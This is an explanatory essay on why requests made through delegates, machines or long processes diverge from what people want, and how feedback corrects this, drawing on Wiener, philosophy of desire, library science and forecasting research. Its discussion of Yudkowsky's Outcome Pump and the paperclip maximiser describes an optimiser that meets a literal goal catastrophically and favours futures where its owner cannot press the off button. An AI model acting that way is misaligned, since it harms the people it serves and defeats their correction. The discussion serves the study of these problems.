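# Why people ask for the wrong thing when goals are reached indirectly, and how feedback along the way corrects it

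## Direct and indirect pursuit of a goal

In *direct pursuit*, a person works toward a goal herself, step by step, and sees the result of each step immediately. In *indirect pursuit*, she reaches the goal through someone or something else (such as an employee, a firm or a machine), through a long causal chain that she starts and then waits on, or through a process she cannot observe. Indirect pursuit requires her to decide in advance what she wants, and people often decide wrongly. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this problem around 1960, and psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have since worked on different parts of it.

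Two people are travelling separately to a friend's house for dinner. One drives herself. When she sees that the river has flooded the road, she turns off, although she had not planned for floods and would not have mentioned them if asked that morning where she was going. The other has given an address and rides in the back of a van with no windows. If two towns have a street of that name and the van goes to the wrong one, the passenger does not find out until she arrives.

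The passenger's *goal* is the result she wants, including conditions she has not put into words, such as arriving dry and before the food is cold. Her *request* is what she actually asked for, here the address she gave. The *delegate* is the person, organisation or machine that carries out the request, here the driver. *Feedback* is information about the current state that can change the next action. The woman driving her own car has it throughout the journey. The passenger has only *outcome feedback*, which is about the final result. A window would give her *process feedback*, which is about the steps before it. Without a window, the journey can *drift*, or move toward a result she would reject if she saw it clearly, even if the driver makes no mistakes. A screen showing the distance left to the address would not help much, because the distance would fall steadily even if the address were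 in the wrong town. That distance is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal that leaves out part of what matters.

### Purpose and the margin of error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used feedback, already an engineering term, to define purpose. The paper grew out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which used tracking data to calculate where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. A gunner could not steer the shell after firing it, so he had to use whatever he knew about the aircraft when aiming.

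Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement, though regular, tends toward no final condition. They took the idea from voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water to her mouth chooses the purpose, while her body determines which muscles contract, how far and in what order.

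Rosenblueth and colleagues use "feedback" to mean that an object is controlled by "the margin of error at which the object stands ..." relative to a fairly specific goal. In symbols (not theirs), if *g* is the goal and *x* the current state, the error is *e* = *g* − *x*, and the next action depends on *e*. A hand that starts eight centimetres from a glass and closes half the remaining gap with each movement is four centimetres away, then two, then one. They call this feedback negative because it restrains movements that would otherwise go past the goal. The correction can also be too large. If each movement is two and a half times the gap, the hand goes from eight centimetres short to twelve beyond, and then to eighteen short. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that swings more and more widely as it follows a moving light, and compare it to patients with cerebellar disease, whose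 hands shake harder as they bring a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills.

Some purposeful acts get no feedback while they last. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve impulses from its eye would probably not reach the muscles in time to alter the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that any purposeful act needs some signal from the goal at some time, but the whole signal may come before the act begins. A request made to a delegate who is out of sight is like the snake's strike. The person can inform herself as carefully as she likes before she makes it, but nothing she might have learned along the way can then alter it. Prediction makes up for part of this loss, as when a cat runs toward the place where the mouse is going, but Rosenblueth and colleagues judge continuous feedback more effective, particularly when the target moves.

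The definition takes *g* as given, so it does not yet account for the passenger's difficulty. The van driver has excellent feedback. He sees each junction, compares his position with the address and corrects his course. But he uses that feedback to reduce the distance between the van and the requested address to zero, not to check whether the request matches the passenger's goal. Only the passenger could notice a mismatch, and she cannot see out of the van.

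### Wiener's argument about information and power

Wiener (1960) returned to feedback in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued against the belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He granted that they may eventually be able to understand any machine. But machines do many tasks much faster than people, so someone may understand how a machine did its work only long after the work is over. Criticism of the machine, though possible in theory, would then no longer matter. Similarly, a driver watching the road may still hit a wall if she sees it too late to react.

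Machines that learn make this worse, in his view. His example was a checkers program at IBM. Learning machines of this sort used their record of won and lost games to adjust the weight they gave to factors such as the number and mobility of pieces. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, the checkers program could beat the man who had programmed it. The designer and operator of such a machine no longer follow many of the steps behind its moves, so they are badly placed to foresee consequences outside the game in time to step in.

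The rest of Wiener's argument depends on his remark that "human action is a feedback action". People act by comparing what is happening with what they want. They therefore need more than a way to change the machine's course, such as an off switch. They also need the information that would lead them to use it at the right moment.

Wiener's medical example is locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he gets no signals from his muscles, tendons and organs about what position he is in or whether he is about to fall, so he cannot stand. Wiener thought this could be as great a deprivation as paralysis.

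In Wiener's example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have halted the line on any day of those six months. The number of bottles was a good proxy for profit only as long as people were buying. He went bankrupt because of *delay*, the time between an action and the moment its effect can be observed. In other settings, delay also leads people to correct too much.

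The opposite case is having information without the power to act on it. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water while his master is away, and it keeps fetching until he is close to drowning. Wiener tells the story directly after a warning that people may not know until too late when to turn off a fast machine. It fits rather badly there, because the boy knows the broom should stop. In Goethe's version, he has forgotten the spell to stop it. Wiener does add that a boy who had to look up the spell in his master's books might have drowned before he found it.

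Passengers in driverless taxis can find themselves in a position like the apprentice's. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) describes a ride that Mike Johns, an AI consultant, took to the airport in Phoenix, Arizona. The car, run by Waymo, circled a parking lot eight times. A support agent told him over the speakers that staff could not control the car but were trying to get it to pull over, and she told him to use the app on his phone. It took five to seven minutes to end the circling, and Johns nearly missed his flight. He could see what was happening but could do almost nothing about it, and the agent could do little more. *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (ABC7, 2026) describes a more frightening ride, which Elliot Slade took along Highway 101 to San Francisco. By his account, the car went through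 the cones of a construction zone and sped up. Police followed it.

In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man owns a talisman that grants three wishes, and he wishes for £200. Soon afterwards a visitor from the factory where his son works reports that the machinery has killed the son, and that the company admits no responsibility but offers £200 in consolation. Between the wish and the visit, the father does not know how the money is coming and cannot stop it. His two remaining wishes only let him make further requests, again without knowing how they will be granted. After the second wish the son comes back as a ghost, and the father uses the last one to send the ghost away.

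The driver of an ordinary car can usually both see the road and steer. People probably mistake one ability for the other so easily because they usually have both.

Wiener concludes that when people use a machine they cannot efficiently interrupt, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". He had nuclear war in mind, where a machine trained on a war game whose rules for victory differ from what a country actually wishes for may well find a policy that wins under those rules but destroys the country. He thinks similar difficulties also arise wherever two parties work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. A scientist who hopes that research will serve human ends takes part in a process for which fifty years are like a day in one person's life, and she sees only a small piece of it. Her pursuit of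 that goal is indirect even though no literal-minded machine stands between her and the result.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program Wiener had used, replied in *Science* in September 1960 that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to show are those its programmer specified in advance, or others that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified, according to the extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. This contradicts Wiener's thesis that machines can go beyond the limitations of their designers, but it does little to answer his worry about purposes. If a machine only follows what people have specified, it will not observe a condition its owner forgot to include, so the father in the story would get his £200 under Samuel's account as surely as under Wiener's.

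A few years later, Wiener explicitly compared direct and indirect pursuit in *God and Golem, Inc.* He writes that people can always ask for something other than what they really want, but that this possibility is most serious when the process is indirect and they cannot tell until the very end how far their wish has been fulfilled. Ordinarily, people check their progress against *intermediate goals*, states they aim at or look for because they think these lie on the way. In that case "the feedback goes through us", and they can turn back. Someone who builds the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect before it finishes loses the chance to turn back and has to foresee every step at the start. A person acting for herself needs only what Wiener calls tentative foresight, which reaches to a certain point and continues from there as new difficulties come up. He adds that he would hate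 to ride on the first trial of an automatically steered car unless it had a handle that let him take over if he found himself headed for a tree.

### The claim and what it assumes

The argument that emerges from these texts has four steps.

1. A request leaves out conditions the person cares about.
2. In direct pursuit, seeing a bad state brings the missing condition to mind.
3. Indirect pursuit removes or postpones that sight.
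4. So errors in the request survive until the result arrives.

The father with the monkey's paw made this omission when he wished for money. He did not say that his son must not die for it, and it would have been strange if he had. The Outcome Pump, a more recent thought experiment about a wish-granting machine, involves the same kind of omission. Neither story is evidence that real requests fail in this way, or of how often they do.

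The conclusion also needs an unlisted assumption, that the delegate will not supply the missing condition. Many delegates do supply it, as when a taxi driver goes round a flooded road without being told to. This does not happen in Wiener's tales because the magic is literal-minded and "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected much the same of machines. He also doubted that a delegate could be both perfectly obedient and intelligent enough to do better, and compared the wish for one to a contradiction in slavery, where the master wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient. A delegate who understands enough to repair a request can also depart from it when the person meant exactly what she asked for.

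The claim that sight brings a missing condition to mind is psychological, and Wiener offers no experiment to support it. Research on steering comes close to providing one. The radio programme 99% Invisible asks listeners to mime steering a car into the right-hand lane. Most people, though they change lanes every day, turn the imaginary wheel to the right and then back to the centre, which would take a real car round a corner. To change lanes, a driver must continue past the centre and turn about as far to the left, so that the car straightens out.

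Xu (2016), in *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control*, measured the omission with a return ratio, which is the part of the car's change of heading that the driver undoes by the end of the manoeuvre, divided by the largest change of heading reached. A ratio of 1 means the car has straightened completely, and 0 means it has not straightened at all. In a simulator that did not move, with the picture switched off, 41 drivers averaged 0.30. Xu kept those who made the error clearly, and 17 of them went on to a test track, where they steered a real car at about 45 kilometres an hour while an experienced driver worked the pedals. They averaged 1.06 with shutter glasses blocking their sight and 1.07 when they could see. The same people had averaged 0.16 in the dark simulator, and they averaged only 0.31 when they went back to it afterwards. Feeling the car move was evidently enough to prompt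 the missing half of the manoeuvre, but not to make it precise. Each driver's ratio varied far more from trial to trial without sight (a standard deviation of 0.46) than with it (0.18).

99% Invisible, which interviewed Steve Cloete, an engineer from the same university, gives a slightly different account, in which drivers in the real car made the error on their first few blind runs and then improved. In both accounts, the error returns once the motion of the car is gone.

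These results support something close to the psychological step in the argument. A competent person's plan can lack a part that feedback regularly supplies, and she can go for years without noticing. But the drivers knew they wanted to end up travelling straight in the next lane, and they left out a movement needed to get there. The steering results don't show whether seeing a bad state reminds people equally well of a condition on the goal itself.

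### Four conditions for correction

Feedback can correct an error in a request when four conditions hold: the bad state is visible, the person recognises it as bad, she learns of it in time, and she is able and willing to change course. The first three conditions are parts of what Wiener called information. The fourth combines his idea of the power to intervene with the person's willingness to do so.

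Someone who delegates a task can often see only part of how it is going, because what the delegate reports is a proxy. In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener suggests a way for someone who reads only English to check a machine translation into Danish. A second, independent machine translates the Danish back, and the reader checks whether the result is recognisably equivalent to the original. He presents passing this test as necessary but not sufficient. A Danish version could pass it and still read badly to a Dane.

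People can also watch something go wrong without recognising it. When Johns's taxi first began to circle, he thought a friend was playing a prank. Wiener makes this point in criticising failsafe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. These devices work against a danger the designer already understands, but are of very little value against one nobody has recognised. His example was again atomic war. No one had experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so the people watching a war game had little basis for judging which of its victories to distrust.

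"In time" means while some available action would still change the result. How long that window lasts depends on the process as well as the person. The driver facing a wall may have less than a second, while the factory owner had months. The father in Jacobs's story recognises what has gone wrong as soon as he hears of it, but his son is already dead.

A person may fail to change course because she lacks the means, like the apprentice, or because she has them and doesn't use them. Wiener thought that some people hand decisions to machines to escape responsibility for them, much as an army mixes blank cartridges with the live ones it issues to a firing squad. Someone with that motive has a reason not to intervene even when she sees that something is going wrong. Wiener admits that the motive is hard to establish in any given case, and he doesn't estimate how common it is.

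## How a request differs from what the person wants

The argument drawn from Wiener begins with the claim that a request leaves out conditions the person cares about, since nobody lists every condition. Philosophers of desire disagree about where the missing conditions belong, and their answers affect what a delegate should do when one of those conditions isn't met.

### What "I want to catch a fish" leaves open

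Delia Graff Fara (2012), in *Specifying Desires*, describes Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. She wants one that is edible and big enough for a meal, so catching a poisoned minnow would not satisfy any desire of hers. Fara holds that the sentence "Fiona wants to catch a fish" is still true, because a true report of a desire can be less specific than the desire itself. On standard accounts, reports of belief do not work this way. If Fiona believes that she has caught a fish, a poisoned minnow on her hook is enough to make the belief true.

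In *Getting what you want*, Lyndal Grant and Milo Phillips-Brown (2019) argue that someone can want to drink milk without having a desire that any milk at all would satisfy. Many philosophers had assumed the opposite, on the view that desire works the same way as belief. Critics had disputed Fara's intuitions about when people get what they want, so Grant and Phillips-Brown argue from behaviour. In their example, Millie is eating a cookie and says that she wants some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She leaves it there, which suggests that drinking it would not satisfy her desire.

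1. People are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires.
2. Millie wants to drink milk.
3. She is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes it is the only milk she can get.
4. So she wants to drink milk, but has no desire that just any drink of milk would satisfy.

Someone who thinks the sentence does state Millie's desire in full can reply that she is disposed to drink even the spoiled milk, but her desire not to be sick stops her. Some people do have conflicting desires like this. Portia, for example, wants a Porsche but does not buy one, because the price would ruin her. But Portia is still drawn to the car, whereas nothing about sour, lumpy milk attracts Millie.

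Grant and Phillips-Brown's second example is harder to explain away. Trina wants a tree planted in her garden by tonight to hide a neighbour's full-size plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*. She believes the only trees she can get today are bonsais. A bonsai would hide nothing, but it would do no harm either, and someone else has offered to plant one where it would be out of her way. Trina doesn't care whether he does. She makes no effort to get a bonsai, and she has no competing desire that would explain why.

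The philosopher David Braun has defended the opposing view in two ways. Hadis Farokhi Kakesh (2023) explains them in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, using her own example. Jamie says he wants a Persian rug, meaning one for his living room, and his mother gives him one made to hang on a wall. Braun would say that Jamie has two desires, one for a Persian rug and one for a Persian rug for his living room. On this view, Jamie is disappointed because the gift satisfies only the first. Braun also suggests that people can say something false while asserting something true, like a teacher who says she wants "everyone" to arrive on time but means only her students.

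In reply to the second idea, Grant and Phillips-Brown say that the teacher would take back the word "everyone" if pressed. But Millie would not take back her statement that she wants milk if someone pointed out that she wants fresh milk, because both are true. Farokhi Kakesh rejects both of Braun's defences but shares his conclusion. She thinks the sentence does state Jamie's desire, once the context settles what kind of rug he means.

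None of these theories helps a delegate who has only the words "get me a Persian rug". "For the living room" may be part of the same desire, part of another desire or part of the context, but it is not in the request. The theories do differ on how far a bad result counts as success. If someone buys Portia the car with her money, she gets something she wanted at a price she would have refused. Spoiled milk gives Millie nothing, but a delegate who treated every missing condition as a separate desire would count it as a partial success.

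### Desires that lapse

A person can also stop wanting something before getting it. Ashley Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, discusses Tom, who wants to eat but loses his appetite and goes to bed. Going to bed doesn't seem to frustrate his earlier desire. If he eats anyway to avoid offending his host, the meal doesn't seem to satisfy that desire either.

The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley concluded that a desire relates a person to two propositions, the object of the desire (for example, that Tom eats) and its condition (roughly, that Tom still wants to). If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled. According to *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their article, they compare this to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if its condition fails.

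Shaw thinks the puzzle comes from an ambiguity in the word "satisfied". It can mean that what the person wanted has happened, or that the desire has ended in its normal way, as hunger ends through eating. A pill that removes hunger does not satisfy it in the second sense. A meal Tom eats after his hunger has gone does not satisfy it in that sense either, because no hunger is left for it to end. Shaw therefore sees no need for a separate category of cancelled desires.

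People seldom make their requests conditional on still wanting what they asked for. If Tom loses his appetite while cooking for himself, he stops cooking. But if he ordered dinner an hour ago, the restaurant still delivers it, because his order did not depend on his still being hungry.

McDaniel and Bradley applied their idea widely. For example, they suggested that someone's desire for Bob to be happy is conditional on his happiness not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. *Desires with Presuppositions* objects that the person still wants Bob to be happy but wants even more to avoid the deaths, so the first desire is outweighed rather than cancelled. Bradley agreed in a comment under the post. The post also argues that someone who wants tea only if there is sugar probably has an unconditional desire for tea with sugar, which is thwarted if there is no sugar. The test is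 whether the person would regard going without as a loss.

A good delegate would respond differently in each case. If Tom is no longer hungry, the cook can stop. If one way of making Bob happy would kill people, the delegate should look for another. If there is no sugar, someone should go and buy some. The delegate cannot work out which of these to do from the words "dinner", "make Bob happy" and "tea" alone.

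### The Outcome Pump

All these examples involve small losses and ordinary helpers. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a very powerful device that carries out a request without understanding the person making it. Like Wiener's literal-minded magic, the device grants exactly what its owner specifies.

The Outcome Pump contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the owner chooses heads and tosses a coin, she sees it come up heads. She can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. With a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times as often as heads. If *P(o)* is the ordinary probability of an outcome *o* and *r(o)* is the probability that it triggers a reset (the notation is not Yudkowsky's), then the new probability of *o* is proportional to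 *P(o)* × (1 − *r(o)*). The pump therefore favours outcomes that have a low chance of triggering a reset and are not too unlikely to begin with.

The pump's owner, who uses a wheelchair, is outside a burning building where her elderly mother is trapped. The pump cannot take instructions in English, but it can scan and match patterns. She holds up a photograph of her mother and has the pump identify her mother's whole body. Using distance as a proxy for rescue, she makes a reset less likely the further her mother gets from the centre of the building. She expects a fire engine or a strong runner to come to the rescue. Instead, the gas main explodes and throws her mother's body high into the air.

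Some invented numbers show why the pump might produce the explosion. Suppose firefighters have a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother 30 metres away, and an explosion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of throwing her 100 metres. Suppose also that the owner has set the probability of a reset at 99.9999% for 30 metres and 99% for 100 metres. Each outcome's weight is its original chance multiplied by its chance of avoiding a reset. The rescue's weight is 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in a hundred million, and the explosion's is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. Switching on the pump therefore changes the explosion from a hundred times less likely than the rescue to a hundred times more likely.

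Yudkowsky then has the owner add a patch, a rule that makes a reset almost certain if the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. This time her mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. More patches could forbid crumbling walls, or having a rescue worker remove the body after the fire is out. But each patch covers only a route the owner has already imagined. She forbids the explosion because she can foresee that it would kill her mother, and she rejects that result. The patch blocks that route but doesn't enable the pump to judge others.

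The pump also has a Regret Button. Under every setting, pressing it makes a reset almost certain, so the pump should avoid futures that upset the owner enough to press it. After the explosion she reaches for the button, but a burning beam crushes her before she can press it.

The button fails because an owner who can't reach it leaves it unpressed, just as a contented owner does. The pump's settings penalise only the press, so both kinds of future escape the penalty. Yudkowsky mentions that the owner can't remember ever pressing the button, but this is little reassurance, because the pump makes presses rare whether or not it serves her well. An ordinary off switch that did not affect the scoring would at least not lead the pump to favour futures in which she can't use it, though it would still have come too late to save her mother.

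### Why the request sounds safe

Yudkowsky designed the pump to be literal-minded, so the story cannot show how often real delegates behave that way. But his explanation of why a person would make such a dangerous request doesn't depend on the pump. He thinks "Get my mother out of the building" sounds safer than it is because "you don't even consider the plans that you assign extreme negative values". A person who checks the request by imagining ways to carry it out will think of ladders, firefighters and wet blankets, which are all acceptable, so the request seems acceptable too. If he is right, the most terrible plans are also the ones she is least likely to think of forbidding.

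Yudkowsky's evidence is an episode from biology. Some early biologists expected that if nature selected groups for small populations, individuals would evolve to breed less. When researchers enforced that kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. In his view, the biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. One episode does not establish a general fact about minds, and people can imagine horrible plans when they expect a trick. In "The Monkey's Paw," a wish for £200 is granted as compensation for a son's death, and most readers of the story who made the same wish would add a condition to protect their children.

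Psychologists who study loopholes have offered another explanation. People usually work out what a speaker means by ambiguous words so easily that they don't notice doing it. An engineer who writes down a quantity for a machine to maximise reads it the same way and sees her own intention in it. On this account, the problem arises before she considers any plans, because she doesn't realise that her request differs from her goal.

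If Yudkowsky's explanation is right, it should help to search for horrible ways of meeting the request. If the psychologists' explanation is right, it may help more to show the request to someone who does not know what it is for.

### Requests shaped by what the asker expects

The owner of the pump at least tried to describe the result she wanted. In everyday life, people often ask instead for what they guess the helper can provide, or for a means they have already chosen, and librarians get both kinds of request.

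Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, a 1968 article, describes four levels through which a need passes before it reaches the librarian:

- **The visceral need** is an actual but unexpressed need for information, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction.
- **The conscious need** is a mental description of an ill-defined area of indecision. Spoken aloud, it would probably ramble.
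- **The formalized need** is a qualified and rational statement of the question.
- **The compromised need** is the question as the person presents it to the library, after recasting it to suit what she thinks the files can deliver.

In the last step, the person leaves conditions out and also changes her question to fit her picture of the library, which is often wrong. Librarians told Taylor about someone who asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* and turned out to be working on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. Another person asked whether a certain place existed, and the inquiry became a search for information on rat repellents. Answering either request as asked could have left the person without the information they needed.

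A skilled librarian works backwards from the compromised question to the formalized need, and if possible to the conscious one. Most of the librarians Taylor interviewed thought it critical to find out why the person wanted the information. Taylor observes that people often cannot define what they want but can discuss why they need it. One librarian distrusted written questions because "you get no feedback with writing".

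Taylor contrasts a question, which the library user and librarian can negotiate, with a command for a specific item. Someone who gives a command assumes that she knows exactly what she wants, how the library is organised, or both. Taylor allows that she may know what she wants but thinks that, with some exceptions, she doesn't know how the library is organised.

Taylor's evidence is thin. In *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (1967), the longer report behind the article, he thanks by name about ten librarians and information specialists who gave him taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. Most worked at companies and research organisations such as Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation. He chose people in such posts partly because they had to understand a question before they could answer it, and they may well have remembered mainly the requests that changed most.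 His claim that inquirers seldom ask at first for what they want rests on the interviewees' experience, since nobody had counted how often it happened.

Programmers call a related mistake the "XY problem". As xyproblem.info defines it, a person wants to do X and thinks doing Y would accomplish it, but doesn't know how to do either and asks only about Y. In one of the site's examples, Bob asks how to print the last three characters of a filename. Another user wonders why he wants them and correctly guesses that he is after the extension, the part of the name that shows the type of file. Extensions vary in length, so a correct answer to Bob's question would give "peg" for "photo.jpeg".

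Raymond Chen (2006), in *Before you develop a solution, make sure you really understand the problem*, describes the same thing happening in requests for technical help. He writes that people "solve" half of their problem, then ask for help with the other half, and that this second half makes no sense. For example, they ask for a regular expression (a pattern that a program uses to search text) that matches everything except a certain string. The literal answer is often very messy, and a simpler pattern with a little ordinary programming would usually work better.

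Another example on xyproblem.info resembles the Outcome Pump but involves no magic. A user called Angela scans her own computer with a program that prints lines naming its operating system, and she asks how to change those lines. Someone suggests not running that part of the scan. This would remove the lines from her screen, which satisfies a natural reading of her request. But she wants to stop other people from finding out which operating system she uses, and they could still run the scan themselves.

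More careful wording would not have helped Bob or Angela. "The last three characters" is perfectly precise. Bob had put an intermediate goal in the place of his goal, and the more exactly a delegate carried out his request, the more surely it would fail on a four-letter extension. If he had written the code himself and tried it on a folder of photographs, he would have seen "peg" and known that something was wrong. (Bob's goal was sound. Goals themselves can also be mistaken, which is a different trouble.)

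### Delegates who understand the asker

The second user guessed the purpose behind Bob's question because it looked odd, without having to see Bob's code fail. This is a serious objection to the argument drawn from Wiener, which assumes that delegates will not make such guesses.

It may even be better to leave things out. Farokhi Kakesh cites the philosopher Kent Bach, who says that language works far more efficiently when speakers let listeners fill the gaps. Spelling everything out can also mislead, because it adds unnecessary precautions. If someone asks a friend to bring milk "that is not spoiled", the friend will wonder whether something went wrong last time. Bach thinks literalism is appropriate when people write contracts or program computers.

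A delegate can understand a request perfectly and still not do what the person meant. Research on loopholes deals with such cases. A parent tells a child to put the tablet down, and the child lays it on the table and goes on watching. A tenant whose landlord asks for some weeding pulls up three weeds and stops. Adding caveats to a request may only create more loopholes. Saying "you know what I mean" can work on a child, because the child can no longer pretend to have misunderstood, but it would have no effect on a machine that only maximises the quantity it has been given.

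Language models, the AI systems that answer requests written in ordinary language, are the obvious test of the objection. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that they are evidence against an older fear. By his account, people who theorised about AI safety around 2015 commonly expected designers to give a powerful system one specific goal, perhaps as a hand-written mathematical function. The goal would be slightly wrong, and the system would pursue it rigidly to disaster, as in the stock example of a machine told to make as many paperclips as it can. Barnett says that language models usually carry out instructions in the way the user meant. His claim is about what the models do once they have understood an instruction, and he does not accuse the earlier writers of thinking that a superintelligent machine could not understand English.

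Yudkowsky added a note to his essay in May 2024 complaining that people were misrepresenting it. The essay was about how complex human values are. He thinks this matters for AI because it affects how much a designer must get a machine to want, however much the machine already knows. He denies having argued that a superintelligent machine would struggle to understand or predict human values, and points out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI.

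The note answers a claim about understanding, but Barnett's claim is about behaviour, so the note does not settle the disagreement. The essay allows for a safe genie, one that shares all its owner's standards of judgement and would hardly need a request. Barnett's observation suggests that training has given language models a working substitute for many of those standards, which the owner of the pump had to supply by hand. The models may share the standards, or they may only have learned to act on them in familiar situations, and their usual good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act in unfamiliar ones. Much also depends on what "usually" means in practice, which requires measuring how often AI agents depart from what people intended.

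### Intentions that are not yet settled

Even a delegate who understands a person completely and wants to help can only carry out intentions that person already has. Farokhi Kakesh imagines questioning Jamie about his rug. Jamie says that one that hangs on the wall would be nice, but he really wants one for his living room. He rejects a stolen rug and one that would give his family a fatal skin disease. The questions could go on forever, but anyone who knew Jamie could answer these for him. He had settled views about stolen rugs before anyone asked, even if he had never put them into words.

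The case is different if Jamie's partner brings home a living-room rug with a slightly different pattern from the one he had in mind, and he is happy with it. Farokhi Kakesh's main answer is that Jamie has compromised. The new rug frustrates his old desire but satisfies a new one, which he formed on seeing it. She also mentions the possibility that he was wrong about his own desire and would have liked any Persian rug all along. In that case, a partner who knew Jamie better than he knew himself could have predicted his reaction from what he already wanted. But if he compromised, the desire that the rug satisfied did not exist when he made his request, so the partner could have predicted his reaction only by guessing how his desires would change.

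Yudkowsky gives harder examples. In one, a car kills the family dog as it runs to alert a firefighter, and the mother lives. He thinks this is clearly acceptable, though it would be better if the dog lived too. He then asks about trading a convicted murderer's life for the mother's, and whether it matters that the murderer dies trying to save her. He also asks whether her life would be worth every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, including people's memories of it, and whether the answer changes if she has only eighteen months to live. He writes as though the owner's brain already contains an answer to each question, as part of a large but finite set of judgements. That may be true of some questions, but the owner might have to think about others, and her answer might depend on what she thought of first. In such a case she would not yet have an answer for a delegate to follow, so the delegate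 would be deciding for her.

Library users show a milder form of this. One of Taylor's students wanted to learn how a particular amplifier worked in a particular memory unit. When he ran out of sources on that model, he asked instead how such amplifiers work in general. He may have discovered that he needed the general answer, or he may have settled for what the library had. Taylor expected a person's underlying need to change as they learn more, so he doubted that anyone should treat an inquiry as a single event. The librarians he interviewed sometimes interrupted the conversation to make a brief search, then showed the person what they had found and asked, "Is this what you mean?"

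## Wanting the wrong thing and finding out on the way

Someone who sees a first result may learn that she worded her request badly, or that she wanted the wrong thing. A woman who asks for a house by the sea and gets one that floods every winter worded her request badly, because she wanted a dry house all along. Suppose instead that the house is dry, sunny and just as she imagined it, but after a month she is bored and misses the city. Better wording would not have helped her, because she wanted the wrong thing.

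Psychologists call this *miswanting*. In *Miswanting*, first published in 2000, Gilbert and Wilson (2006) treat wanting as a prediction of liking. Someone who says she wants a doughnut is predicting that eating it will make her feel better than she does now. Such predictions can be wrong even when people get exactly what they asked for. In one of their examples, a person orders a cheeseburger that looks and smells as cheeseburgers always do, but finds that she has no interest in eating it.

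This theory doesn't cover all wanting. A mother who wants her children to be safe after her death is not predicting that she will enjoy their safety. But many goals do depend on predicting how we will feel, and researchers can test such predictions by asking people how an event will make them feel, then asking how they feel once it has happened.

*Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) describes a study the two ran with Elizabeth Dunn. First-year students predicted how happy they would be overall, on a scale from 1 (unhappy) to 7 (happy), in various university houses where they might live the following year. The university then assigned the houses at random, and a year later the researchers asked the students how happy they were. Students in undesirable houses had predicted 3.43 on average and reported 5.37. Students in desirable houses had predicted 5.96 and reported 5.45. They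 had expected the house to make a difference of about two and a half points, but it made a difference of less than a tenth of a point.

The students' predictions mostly followed physical features such as a house's beauty and location. Their happiness a year later had much more to do with their social life, including how they got on with their roommates, who were the same whichever house they got. Yet when asked directly what makes people happy, the students ranked social features above physical ones. Wilson and Gilbert attribute this mistake to an isolation effect, in which people comparing options focus on the differences and neglect what the options share. In a second experiment, students who had just thought about what the houses had in common gave social life more weight.

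A student who asked for a handsome house and got it would have had no complaint about how the university handled her request. Living there would not have taught her much, because she would have been happy, roughly as she expected, and could not have spent the same year in an ugly house to compare.

### How much of the error lies in the questions

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people in many such studies misunderstood the researchers' question. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Someone who has just imagined the event may think the first question is about how she will feel when thinking about it. Her prediction can then be correct and still not match her later answer.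 If people did read the question this way, they misunderstood it as they might an ambiguous request.

To test this, Levine and colleagues questioned 394 American undergraduates who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. Their predictions were almost identical. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 and 7.50, and McCain's 3.01 and 3.06. In the days after the election, students who rated their general happiness showed the usual error, as both camps felt less strongly than they had predicted. The predictions of students who rated their feelings about Obama's victory were much more accurate. McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's were slightly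 happier than they had expected. The correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.89 for the specific question and 0.30 for the general one.

Levine and colleagues then asked other students how they had understood this kind of question about the next election. Depending on the answer options, between 75 and 81 per cent of those who got the general version said they had taken it to be about the election result.

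An exam study showed how much difference the misreading makes. Students predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after a disappointing grade, and 77 per cent of them got one. Those asked the question in the usual way were 1.94 points happier than they had predicted. The researchers first asked the other students how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clear that "in general" did not mean their feelings about the grade. The error in this group was 0.63 points.

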